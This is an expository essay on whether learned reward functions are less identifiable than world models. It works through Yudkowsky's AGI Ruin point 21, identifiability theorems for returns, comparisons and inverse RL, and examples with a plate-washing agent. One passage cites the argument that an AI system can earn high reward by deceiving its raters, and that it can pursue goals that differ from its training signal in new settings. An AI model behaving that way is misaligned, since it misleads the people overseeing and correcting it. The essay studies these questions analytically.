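# Reward Non-Identifiability When Reward and Dynamics Data Are Equally Dense and Cover the Same States

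## The claim and what it means to equalize the data

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from experience and a numerical score. An agent that plans ahead has to learn how the world changes when it acts and which changes score well. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from advanced AI, a system's knowledge of the world carries over further to new situations than its goals do. Such a gap could arise simply because training usually supplies far more data about the world than about goals. The stronger thesis is that a gap would remain even if the data were equally plentiful, because many scoring rules fit the same evidence, while the world works in only one way.

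### States, actions, rewards and returns

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that has to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. The state is the situation at one moment, which here means where the plate is, whether it is dirty, and what the agent is holding. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as washing the plate. The dynamics, usually written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. If washing gets a dirty plate clean nine times in ten, then P(clean | dirty, wash) = 0.9. The reward R(s, a, s′) is the number assigned to the step from s to s′ under action a. A policy gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state.

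One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

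A model-based agent first learns estimates of P and R, then uses them to find a good policy, for instance by predicting the results of actions it has not taken. The learned version of P is called a dynamics model or world model, and the learned version of R is called a reward model. The two models can be separate. In *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, the world model generates the next observation, and a small classifier uses that observation to estimate the probability that the task has succeeded. The classifier has its own training set of labeled success states. A model-free agent adjusts its policy or its estimates of return directly, so it may contain no reward model.

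### Estimation error and non-identifiability

The plate shows that a learned model can be wrong either because there is too little data or because no amount of the same kind of data would determine the right answer.

Suppose the agent washes 100 dirty plates and counts how many come out clean. The share of clean plates estimates the true probability of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.03. After 10,000 washes, the standard error is 0.003. This is estimation error, and it shrinks toward zero as the agent washes more plates.

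Now suppose nobody tells the agent the reward for any single step, and it sees only the return of each episode (with γ = 1). Every episode starts with a dirty plate. When the agent gets the plate clean and then stores it, the return is 1. When it stores the plate dirty, the return is 0. How much of the 1 belongs to the washing? Any answer fits. Give x to the wash that gets the plate clean and 1 − x to storing it afterwards, and the total is 1 whatever x is. The ten-thousandth episode leaves x exactly as open as the first one did. (Moving reward between steps like this is a case of potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.)

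The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 for this second kind of problem. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) quotes him asking for a "clear separation" between difficulties that come from finite samples and limits that hold "even from an infinite number of observations". By the textbook definition, a parameter θ is identifiable if different values of θ always produce different distributions of data. When that fails, the set of values consistent with the data and any assumptions is called the identification region. For the plate, that region is every real number x. Assuming that no step has a negative reward shrinks it to the interval from 0 to 1. The reward is then partially identifiable, even though no data were added.

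Researchers who learn rewards from people use the same idea. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, ask whether infinite, exhaustive samples of human preferences would suffice to recover the reward behind them, or at least one that leads to equivalent behavior. That last qualification matters a good deal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make it precise by treating a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. Write R* for the true reward, R′ for a learned one, and g for whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

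f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

The plate example passes this test because every value of x makes washing and then storing the plate better than storing it dirty, so an agent choosing between those two plans behaves correctly without knowing x. A reward function can therefore be badly underdetermined and still be good enough for the task. But the data leave x undetermined, so the reward may not remain good enough if the task changes.

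### Yudkowsky's point 21

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, wrote the best-known version of the claim about knowledge and goals in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal by default. It appeared on the forum LessWrong on June 5.

Point 21 starts with beliefs. Yudkowsky says that questions such as what the environment is really like have "a single answer, or a single bucket of answers", and that a simple training process will push a system into that bucket. He explains, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." When the system's prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the system to reduce the error.

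On this account, the same is not true of goals. In choosing a utility function (a scoring of outcomes that a system acts to maximize), "there are unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints". The second phrase means roughly that a system could examine any of many different goals, find it consistent and keep it. If a goal agrees with the training signal on the cases that come up in training but departs from it elsewhere, training does nothing to correct it. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution, in which natural selection optimized early humans for reproductive success alone, but their descendants extended their abilities as far as Moon landings while no longer pursuing reproductive success very closely. He concludes, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far", where alignment means that the system's goals match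 the ones its training was meant to instill. Critics dispute several of these steps.

The argument has at least three parts. "Reality hits back" could refer to how often errors are corrected, since a wrong prediction is corrected at the very next step, while a wrong goal may go uncorrected for a whole episode. It could also mean that predictions have one right answer and goals do not. The phrase about agreement "on a particular range of test cases" concerns which situations the training data contain. Point 21 doesn't need to separate these parts, since they tend to occur together in practice, but we have to separate them to find out what causes the gap.

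### Scarce labels or ambiguous ones

The first explanation for reward models generalizing worse than world models is that reward labels are scarce. In the household simulator that Gao and colleagues use, the agent receives a new observation after each step, for up to 40 steps, but only one reward at the end, which is 1 for success or 0 for failure. If it finds the plate and picks it up but puts it away unwashed, it gets a 0, with no credit for the steps that helped. Reward labels also tend to cost more. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) gives human preference judgments and expert evaluation of robots as examples. With up to 40 observations for each one-bit reward, we would expect the reward model to generalize worse than the world model.

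The second explanation is ambiguity, which more labels cannot resolve. Skalse and colleagues observe that if two reward functions lead to the same expert behavior, no number of expert demonstrations can distinguish them. Likewise, if two rewards induce the same preferences over whole sequences of steps, no number of comparisons between sequences can distinguish them.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If scarcity is the cause, the remedy is to collect more labels or make them denser. *WoVR* attempts this with a second reward model, alongside its success classifier, that estimates task progress from four consecutive observations. The gap should also close by itself as labeling gets cheaper. If ambiguity is the cause, ten times as many labels of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the same set of candidate rewards, and the learner would still have to pick one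 on other grounds. Narrowing that set requires a different kind of observation or an added assumption, such as the ban on negative rewards above.

There is a serious argument that neither explanation describes a deep property of rewards. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, notes that work on learned models often ignores the reward function, and agrees that learning the reward is "relatively straightforward" when the dynamics model is accurate. But a flawed dynamics model generates states that could never occur in the real environment, and it is unclear what reward those states should have. On this view, a bad reward prediction can result from errors in the dynamics model.

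### Four senses of equal data

"Equal data" can mean several things, and the thesis about rewards looks quite different depending on which of them one holds fixed.

The simplest way to equalize the data is to have as many reward samples as dynamics samples, so that each step of experience includes both. For Timor and colleagues, a dynamics sample is a state, an action and the next state, and a reward sample is a state, an action and the reward. In the household simulator, the two counts differ by a factor of up to 40.

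Both kinds of label must also have the same coverage, meaning that they come from the same states and actions, because equal numbers of labels are of little use otherwise. Equal coverage can still be incomplete. If no training episode contains a cracked plate, the data do not determine what happens when the agent washes one or what reward it should get, and unlimited further data from the same states would not help. The learner's predictions about cracked plates depend on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Point 21 is about new situations, so an asymmetry within the training data is not enough to support it. Inductive bias must work better for dynamics than for rewards.

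Labels can also differ in how much information each one carries. A reward is one number, while a next state may be a camera image or a paragraph listing everything in a cabinet. Even with the same number of samples, the dynamics model therefore has far more numbers to learn from. This doesn't obviously favor the dynamics model, because it also has to predict far more numbers, while the reward model has to predict only one.

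The remaining sense is directness, or whether the label is the quantity itself or something computed from it. In the plate example, the agent saw only episode returns, and no number of them could determine x. If it had received a reward reading at every step, it would have read x off the first successful wash. With a noisy meter, it would have averaged the readings from many washes, leaving only ordinary estimation error.

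Economists and machine-learning researchers infer people's preferences from records of their choices. In the standard setup that Kang (2026) describes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, each record includes a state, the action an expert chose and the next state. Evidence about dynamics and reward comes from the same records, so density and coverage match exactly. But the next state is recorded, while the reward has to be inferred from the expert's choices. Kang shows that without further assumptions the reward is not identifiable, "regardless of how rich the data is", and calls this "a fact about the model" that no estimator could fix.

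Indirect observation can also affect how well a learner models dynamics. The agents in Gao and colleagues' experiments see text descriptions of their surroundings, not the simulator's internal state. In one diagnostic, a trained world model exactly predicted 99.7 percent of held-out observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 percent of those that revealed new objects. A fair comparison must also account for how directly the learner observes the state.

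The thesis assumes that the reward and dynamics data have equally many labels and cover the same states. The data may still determine one more fully than the other. Whether they do depends on how much information each label carries and, above all, on how directly it measures the reward or transition. If this asymmetry disappears once someone labels each step's reward, then it came from how people usually observe rewards. That could still matter a great deal, since for many tasks nobody can directly measure the reward of a single step.

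### Three things called the objective

The word "objective" is ambiguous because writers use it for a reward model, what the designers want, and what a trained agent turns out to pursue.

The reward model is a function fitted to data. One can inspect it, test it on new inputs and prove theorems about which data would identify it. The intended objective is what the designers want, such as clean plates in the cabinet. In Murphy's survey, the reward is misspecified when the two differ: the agent maximizes what the reward function measures and the user does not get what they wanted. Suppose the kitchen's reward comes from a camera, and a dirty plate lying face down looks the same on camera as a clean one. Perfectly dense, perfectly direct labels would then identify the camera's reward function, including this flaw. Timor and colleagues prove a related result: under one standard training method,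 random noise in the rewards averages out over many trajectories, but a systematic bias that shifts the learning signal does not.

The effective objective is the goal that best describes what the trained agent pursues, including in situations it never met in training. It need not match the reward model, and a model-free agent may have an effective objective even though it has no reward model. *AGI Ruin* separates the training signal from the effective objective in point 16, which is that training hard on an exact loss function does not produce a system that keeps pursuing that loss function in new environments. It separates the training signal from the intended objective in points 18 and 20, which are that a system can earn high reward by deceiving the people who assign it and that human raters make systematic errors.

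Point 21 is about the effective objective, whereas the identifiability theorems are mostly about reward functions that someone infers from data. A proof that a given kind of data leaves the reward function undetermined therefore does not by itself show that an agent trained on such data will pursue the wrong goal. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward function is known exactly. For example, an agent trained on the camera's reward function might learn to put anything white and round in the cabinet if plates were the only white, round things in the training kitchen.

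## Theorems on what returns, comparisons and behavior reveal about rewards

Many reward-learning algorithms use episode returns, human rankings or an expert's choices, without access to the reward for each step. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of the reward function each kind of data can determine. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward comes from ambiguity rather than estimation error.

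Skalse and colleagues use a function f that maps each reward function to the data it would generate. This function divides all reward functions into groups whose members produce the same data, so even unlimited data can show only which group contains the true one. They describe each group by the changes one can make to a reward function without altering the data. Ambiguity also carries over from one kind of data to another. If one can compute an expert's policy from a table of action values, then the policy leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the table does.

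A two-move episode illustrates the theorems. From the start, action L leads to state A and action R leads to state B. A and B each have only one action, which ends the episode. The reward for a move depends only on the state and the action, and there is no discounting.

| Move | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| L from the start | 0 | 4 |
| Final move from A | 4 | 0 |
| R from the start | 1 | 1 |
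| Final move from B | 2 | 2 |

Under both reward functions, going through A returns 4 and going through B returns 3.

### Returns and potential shaping

The alternative is a case of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ(s) can be any number for each state s but must be 0 where episodes end. Here Φ(A) = 4 and Φ is 0 everywhere else. The reward for L becomes 0 + 4 − 0 = 4, and the reward for the final move from A becomes 4 + 0 − 4 = 0.

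Returns cannot expose the change because the added terms cancel. Each state's Φ enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives and with a minus sign when it leaves. Over a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in an episode) that runs from s₀ to sₙ, the new return G′ is

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The middle term is zero at the end of an episode. If Φ is also zero at the start, G′ equals G.

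By Theorem 3.7 of Skalse and colleagues, the returns of complete trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping with Φ = 0 at the starting states, plus arbitrary changes to steps that no trajectory can reach. The theorem assumes γ < 1, but the shaping terms also cancel at γ = 1 if every episode ends. Much of the reward remains undetermined, because Φ can take any value at each state other than the starting and final ones.

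The ambiguity disappears if the learner also sees the returns of fragments, where a fragment is any consecutive stretch of a trajectory. The return of a one-step fragment is the reward for that step. In the example, a single observed reward of 0 for the move L would rule out the alternative.

### Comparisons between trajectories

People often find it easier to judge which of two behaviors is better than to score either one. The usual model assumes that they make mistakes, and make more of them when the two returns are close. Given trajectories ζ₁ and ζ₂, the judge prefers ζ₂ with probability

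exp(βG(ζ₂)) / [exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))],

where a higher β means a more reliable judge. At β = 1, the judge prefers a return of 4 to a return of 3 about 73 percent of the time, and a return of 4 to a return of 1 about 95 percent of the time.

If the judge compares fragments of every length, almost no ambiguity about the reward remains (Theorem 3.8). The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. If the judge prefers the step with probability p, the step's reward is (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). This recovers every reward except those for steps that the dynamics make impossible. Comparisons can therefore be as informative as labels.

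However, as Skalse and colleagues note, this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. The learner also has to know β, because choices depend only on the product of β and the reward. And the judge has to say whether a step is better than no step. If the judge only compared single steps with each other, the data would determine the differences between rewards but not their common level, which matters whenever the agent can choose how long an episode lasts.

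Comparisons of complete trajectories are much weaker (Theorem 3.9). They determine only the differences between returns, so they allow all the potential shaping that returns allow, plus shaping that shifts every return by the same constant.

A judge who never errs provides less information, because the error rate reveals how far apart two returns are. Error-free comparisons show only which return is higher, if either. How much information is lost depends on the environment (Theorem 3.10). If there is one state with two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ, then taking the first action twice earns exactly as much as taking the second once, and that tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards. But if the first step of every episode earns a positive reward and all later steps earn nothing, any positive value for that reward produces the same ranking. At best, error-free comparisons of fragments determine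 the reward up to its scale.

Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories cannot distinguish rewards that differ by a change of scale, by potential shaping that shifts all returns equally, or by any change on unreachable steps (Theorem 3.11). In some environments, they leave more than this undetermined. A ranking without magnitudes is a problem when actions have random results. If outcome A ranks above B and B above C, the ranking doesn't determine whether a certain B is better than a coin flip between A and C. With B worth 3 and C worth 0, B is better if A is worth 4, but worse if A is worth 10. Asking the judge to rank gambles would settle this, and Skalse and colleagues prove that such rankings determine the reward up to the three changes listed above.

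### Behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behavior. The standard assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning it takes better actions more often. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of β times the action's value, which is the expected return from taking the action and continuing from there.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why such behavior does not uniquely determine the reward. The action probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the actions in a state. A reward change that shifts all of those values equally, as potential shaping does, therefore has no effect on behavior. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.3) that a noisily rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other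 change, which moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the expected reward the same.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived an explicit formula for rewards that depend only on the state and action. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces the observed policy π, where λ is the amount of noise in the agent's choices and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the next states. Every choice of v gives a different reward function that fits the behavior perfectly. They also give a simple count. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 free, one per state.

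The same paper directly compares reward and dynamics. If the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action, an observer can estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each action leads to each next state, and these estimates converge to the true values. So one long trajectory, like the choice records that economists use, eventually determines the dynamics completely but leaves one number per state in the reward undetermined.

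*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result from finite state and action spaces to very general ones. With one starting distribution and one set of dynamics, behavior still determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on steps with probability zero.

A perfectly optimal agent reveals less about its reward than a noisy one because it makes no mistakes to measure. Its policy shows which actions are best in each state, but not by how much (Theorem 3.2). This assumes that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior.

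The table applies these results to the two-move example. Here l and r are the rewards of L and R, and a and b are the rewards of the final moves from A and B.

| Data | What they determine |
|---|---|
| Reward labels for every step | l = 0, a = 4, r = 1, b = 2 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | The same four values |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | l = 0, 0 < r < b, a > r + b |
| Returns of complete trajectories | l + a = 4, r + b = 3 |
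| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | (l + a) − (r + b) = 1 |
| Noisily rational behavior | (l + a) − (r + b) = 1 |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | l + a > r + b |
| Optimal behavior | l + a > r + b |

The alternative reward, with l = 4 and a = 0, fails the first three rows and satisfies all the others.

### What happens when the dynamics change

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent stays in the environment where it learned the reward and only has to find an optimal policy there. Skalse and colleagues show that complete returns, noisy comparisons and all the kinds of expert behavior above are then sufficient. Error-free comparisons are the exception, because of the problem with gambles. In practice an agent may not find an optimal policy, so it also matters whether the learned reward ranks the other policies correctly. Potential shaping preserves that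 ranking because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, but the wider ambiguity left by watching an optimal agent can change the ranking.

Suppose the destinations are then swapped, so that L leads to B and R leads to A, and the agent knows this. Under the true reward, R followed by the final move from A returns 1 + 4 = 5, and L followed by the final move from B returns 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent should choose R. Under the alternative, R returns 1 + 0 = 1 and L returns 4 + 2 = 6. An agent with the alternative reward therefore chooses L and earns a true return of 2, even though it knows the new dynamics perfectly, plans correctly, and has a reward function that fits every return it saw.

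Potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics if the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Here, the extra 4 was a bonus for arriving at A. If the reward function took the next state as an input, the agent would get the bonus for choosing R after the swap, and it would choose correctly. But this reward function takes only the state and the action as inputs, so it records the bonus as a reward for choosing L, which makes the old dynamics part of the learned reward. As Skalse and colleagues point out, when every action has one certain result, all potential shaping can be written into a state-action reward in this way.

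Adding the next state as an input does not solve the problem. The training data contain no example of L leading to B, so they do not constrain the reward for that step, and the learner's inductive bias determines it.

Labels for every step would have prevented the mistake. The learner would have recorded 0, 4, 1 and 2, and if it knew that rewards depend only on the state and action, those numbers would still be right after the swap. The dynamics model would fail instead, predicting that L leads to A until someone corrected it. The example therefore shows that a reward inferred from returns can fail in a new environment even when the agent knows that environment perfectly, but it does not support the broader claim that knowledge of the world generalizes further than goals.

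### Rewards that depend on the next state

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues describes a more extreme failure, which can occur when rewards depend on where an action leads but the data, such as an expert's policy, reflect only the expected reward of each action.

The plate from earlier comes out of the wash clean nine times in ten. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a clean plate and 0 for a dirty one, so washing has an expected reward of 0.9. A perverse reward of 0 for a clean plate and 9 for a dirty one gives the same expectation, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. An expert with the perverse reward would behave exactly like one with the true reward. If the sponge wears out and only half the plates come out clean, the true expected reward falls to 0.5, but the perverse one rises to 4.5.

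One can also choose the error in advance. To make washing with the worn sponge look as bad as −10, find rewards x for clean and y for dirty such that

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9 and 0.5x + 0.5y = −10.

The solution is x = 3.625 and y = −23.625. There are two equations and two unknowns, so any other target would work as well. The proof uses the same idea. For every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, and for any chosen expected value, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and has that expected value in deployment. The difference can be arbitrarily small. If the chance of a clean plate changed from 0.9 to 0.89, the same construction would work, though it would need larger rewards.

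If the true reward depends only on the state and action, and the learner knows this, the construction is impossible because there is no reward to move between next states. The severity of the theoretical result therefore depends heavily on whether the reward function can take the next state as an input. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that allowing this reveals structure that earlier researchers, including Cao and colleagues, missed. It suits the plate example, where what matters is whether washing works. But the theorem proves only that a bad reward function exists among those that fit the data. A learner with a sensible inductive bias might never choose one that gives a reward of 9 for dirty plates.

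Full returns don't have this particular problem, because they include the reward for the next state that occurred. Episodes in which a wash fails would have different returns from those in which it succeeds.

### Observing the agent in several environments

The observer can repair the failure caused by the swap by also watching the agent after the swap. Before the swap, noisily rational behavior fixes (l + a) − (r + b) = 1. Afterward, the agent's choices fix (l + b) − (r + a) = −3. Together, these equations give l − r = −1 and a − b = 2, which rules out the alternative reward, where l − r = 3. The only things left undetermined are a constant added to both first moves and a constant added to both final moves, and neither affects the choice between L and R.

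An agent with a different discount factor would work just as well. Suppose a second agent has the same rewards but discounts the final move by γ = 0.25. L is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1 and R is worth 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, so this agent prefers R. Under the alternative, L would be worth 4. The second agent's choices help separate immediate rewards from later ones.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the behavior of two noisily rational agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a single constant, if their discount factors or dynamics differ enough. Each agent's behavior leaves one unknown per state, but both must imply the same reward for every state and action, which usually gives enough equations to solve for the unknowns. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives a test for whether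 the dynamics differ enough: a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The condition held in all 100 trials with 18 states, 5 actions and randomly generated dynamics, and also for two gridworlds that differed only in how often the agent slipped in a random direction.

Random dynamics are an easy test, however. Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if some part of the state changes entirely on its own, as the weather does. A reward for sunny days would never influence anyone's choices, so choices cannot reveal it. Such states are common in economics, where firms face market fluctuations they do not control. The missing information is often unimportant because it does not affect which choices are best. In a gridworld with wind, watching four experts under different wind patterns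 was enough to predict optimal behavior under any other pattern, although the reward itself remained ambiguous. That ambiguity would matter if the agent gained some control over the wind.

An experimenter who can choose the environments needs few of them to infer an agent's rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an optimal agent whose reward depends only on its state, and an experimenter who can set the dynamics freely. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two states in each pair. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, so about ten rounds are enough for 1,000 states, and finding the worst state takes about ten more. Then, in every other state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and a gamble between the best and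 worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent switches shows where that state's reward lies between the best and worst. The experimenter can run this test in all states at once, and ten rounds locate every reward to within about a thousandth of the range. The zero point and unit of the reward scale remain undetermined, but they don't affect behavior.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has that much control over a real environment. They also tested a case in which the experimenter can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. Rewards ranged from 0 to 10, and even for the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any reward averaged more than 5.

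In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let a learner choose, from a limited set of environments, the dynamics in which an expert gives each demonstration. They prove a two-part bound on the loss from using the learned reward in a new environment. The first part is estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second is ambiguity about aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behavior in any of the available ones. More demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce this ambiguity.

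Their experiments show both parts. In one, the learner received 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten small environments, and Villin and colleagues measured its worst loss over 1,000 new ones. A reward learned in a single environment had a worst loss of 0.244, while copying the expert's behavior from a single environment did better, at 0.200. This is striking because the usual reason for learning a reward instead of a policy is that rewards should transfer better. Choosing the most informative environment each time reduced the loss to 0.126. In a separate test with 100 mazes, the learner often picked mazes in which the goals were unreachable. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze reveals that all the reachable squares are equally good.

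Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, likewise find that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. With only five queries, demonstrations narrow down the reward most, because each one implies that the expert's action was at least as good as every alternative, but with unlimited queries, comparisons narrow it down more.

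### Restricting the possible rewards

A learner can also reduce ambiguity by assuming more about the reward. A common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so that only the weights are unknown. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. With no restriction on the reward, the rank of their matrix was 552, short of the 799 needed. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment, which left only three unknown weights. Under this assumption, the firm's behavior in two environments determined the reward exactly, with no unknown constant.

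The quality of the result depends on the features. If the firm also cared about something the list omits, the method would still return three precise weights. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids fixing the features in advance. It assumes that many tasks share a small set of underlying reward functions, estimates those functions from behavior across all the tasks, and uses them to predict behavior under new dynamics.

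Another common step is normalization, which adds a rule that selects one reward function from each group. Kang describes versions from economics and machine learning. The selected function is unique, but it need not be the true reward. A simple rule sets v = 0 in the formula of Cao and colleagues, so that the reward is the logarithm of the policy. In the two-move example with β = 1, the agent chooses L 73 percent of the time, which gives rewards of about −0.31 for L, −1.31 for R and 0 for both final moves. After the swap, this reward function still favors L, which is the wrong choice.

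*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) starts from the same ambiguity but looks for rewards that are robust to it instead of assuming it away. This seems more honest when nothing justifies a particular normalization, though it cannot recover information that the data lack.

### When the agent's rationality is unknown

All of these remedies assume a known relationship between what an agent wants and what it does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behavior, including any biases. An observer who knows the person's behavior and the environment perfectly must still infer both the reward function and the planner.

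Without further assumptions this is impossible, since for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. An agent that goes left may want what lies there, may want nothing and go left regardless, or may hate what lies there and be systematically wrong about how to avoid it. Watching it in more environments may not help, because a planner that minimizes reward, given the negative of the true reward, behaves in every environment like a rational planner given the true reward. In the two-move example, such an agent would choose L before the swap and R after it, just as the rational agent does.

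Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, is not enough to infer a person's reward from behavior. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both adds only a few instructions, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's preferences from their opposite. Explanations such as "this person wants nothing and just behaves this way" are also close to the simplest possible. The correct account is probably more complex, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. A short proof shows that sign reversal adds little complexity, given a reasonable programming language. The claim that the correct account is more complex is a conjecture based on informal arguments.

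Simplicity therefore can't pick out the right goals, though it may pick out the right theory of the world. However, people infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behavior, and that a learner would need some of these "normative assumptions" too. They hope a small set would be enough. How accurate the assumptions would need to be is a separate problem. Skalse and Abate point out that standard models of behavior are wrong in known ways. For example, most assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, while behavioral research suggests that discount rates fall with delay.

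The same argument applies to step-by-step labels when people provide them, because a rating is also behavior, and a rater can be biased, confused or careless. A label for every step removes the ambiguity on the steps it covers if the reward comes from an instrument or a game's score. Dense labels from a person determine what that person would say about each step, but inferring what the person wants from those labels still requires an assumption about how the two are related.

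## Theorems on what observations, values and actions reveal about dynamics

Cao and colleagues showed that counting transitions eventually determines the dynamics if the observer sees the states and the agent keeps trying every action in each one. A noisily rational agent will keep trying every action as long as it can get from any state to any other. A perfectly optimal agent usually takes only one action in each state, so even an unlimited record of its behavior shows only where that action leads.

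Reward labels have the same gap, since an action the agent never takes produces no reward label either. When the agent tries every action in every state and the learner sees every state and reward, the data determine both the reward model and the dynamics model. To test whether dynamics are better determined than rewards, we need cases where the learner observes dynamics only indirectly, as it usually observes rewards.

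### Hidden states

A robot usually gets camera images instead of a list of positions and speeds, so it has to learn what the state is as well as how it changes. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, work out when this is possible in a simple kind of world. The state z is a list of numbers that changes according to

z′ = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. The learner sees only x = g(z), where g is an unknown function that scrambles the state without losing any information. It trains an encoder, which turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which uses that list and the action to predict the encoder's output one step later. This is a form of JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. An encoder that always gave the same output would make prediction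 trivially easy, so Zhang and colleagues require its outputs to follow a standard normal distribution.

Given unlimited data, perfect training and two further conditions, the encoder recovers Uz, where U is a rotation that may include a reflection. The predictor gives the true average effect of every action in those rotated coordinates. More data of this kind cannot determine U, but this doesn't harm a planner that encodes its goal with the same encoder, because U preserves distances.

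The two conditions are that a "representation margin" and a "transition margin" are both positive. The representation margin is λ_min − λ_max², where λ_min and λ_max are the shares of the next state's variance that the current state and action predict in the least and most predictable directions. Nonlinear functions of the state have a predictable share of at most λ_max². Suppose one state variable is 90 percent predictable and another only 50 percent. A nonlinear function of the first, such as its square, could be up to 81 percent predictable, and training might favor it over the second variable. With shares of 70 and 60 percent, the margin is 0.6 − 0.49 = 0.11, and this problem cannot arise. The condition seems stricter than necessary, because in experiments with four scrambling functions the errors shrank smoothly as the margin rose from negative to positive.

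The transition margin measures how much the actions vary once the state is fixed, in whichever direction they vary least. To see why it matters, suppose that the state and the action are single numbers and the true dynamics are z′ = 0.5z + 0.3a + noise. If the agent always chooses a = z, the data show only that z′ = 0.8z + noise. The model z′ = z − 0.2a + noise fits just as well, even though it gives the action's effect the wrong sign. Taking a = −1 at z = 1 would lead to 0.2 on average, but the wrong model predicts 1.2. In general, if a = Kz exactly, the data determine the sum A + BK but not A and B separately.

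A little randomness in the actions makes the dynamics identifiable again, but only barely. When the agent chooses a = √(1 − σ²) z + σ × (standard normal noise), with σ = 0.1, the variance of the action given the state is σ² = 0.01. A model with the wrong coefficient of −0.2 on the action, and the best matching coefficient on the state, then adds only 0.0025 to the training mean squared error, on top of about 0.36 that is unavoidable because of noise in the dynamics. If the agent's actions later deviate from its usual ones with a variance of 1, the added error is 0.25, a hundred times as much.

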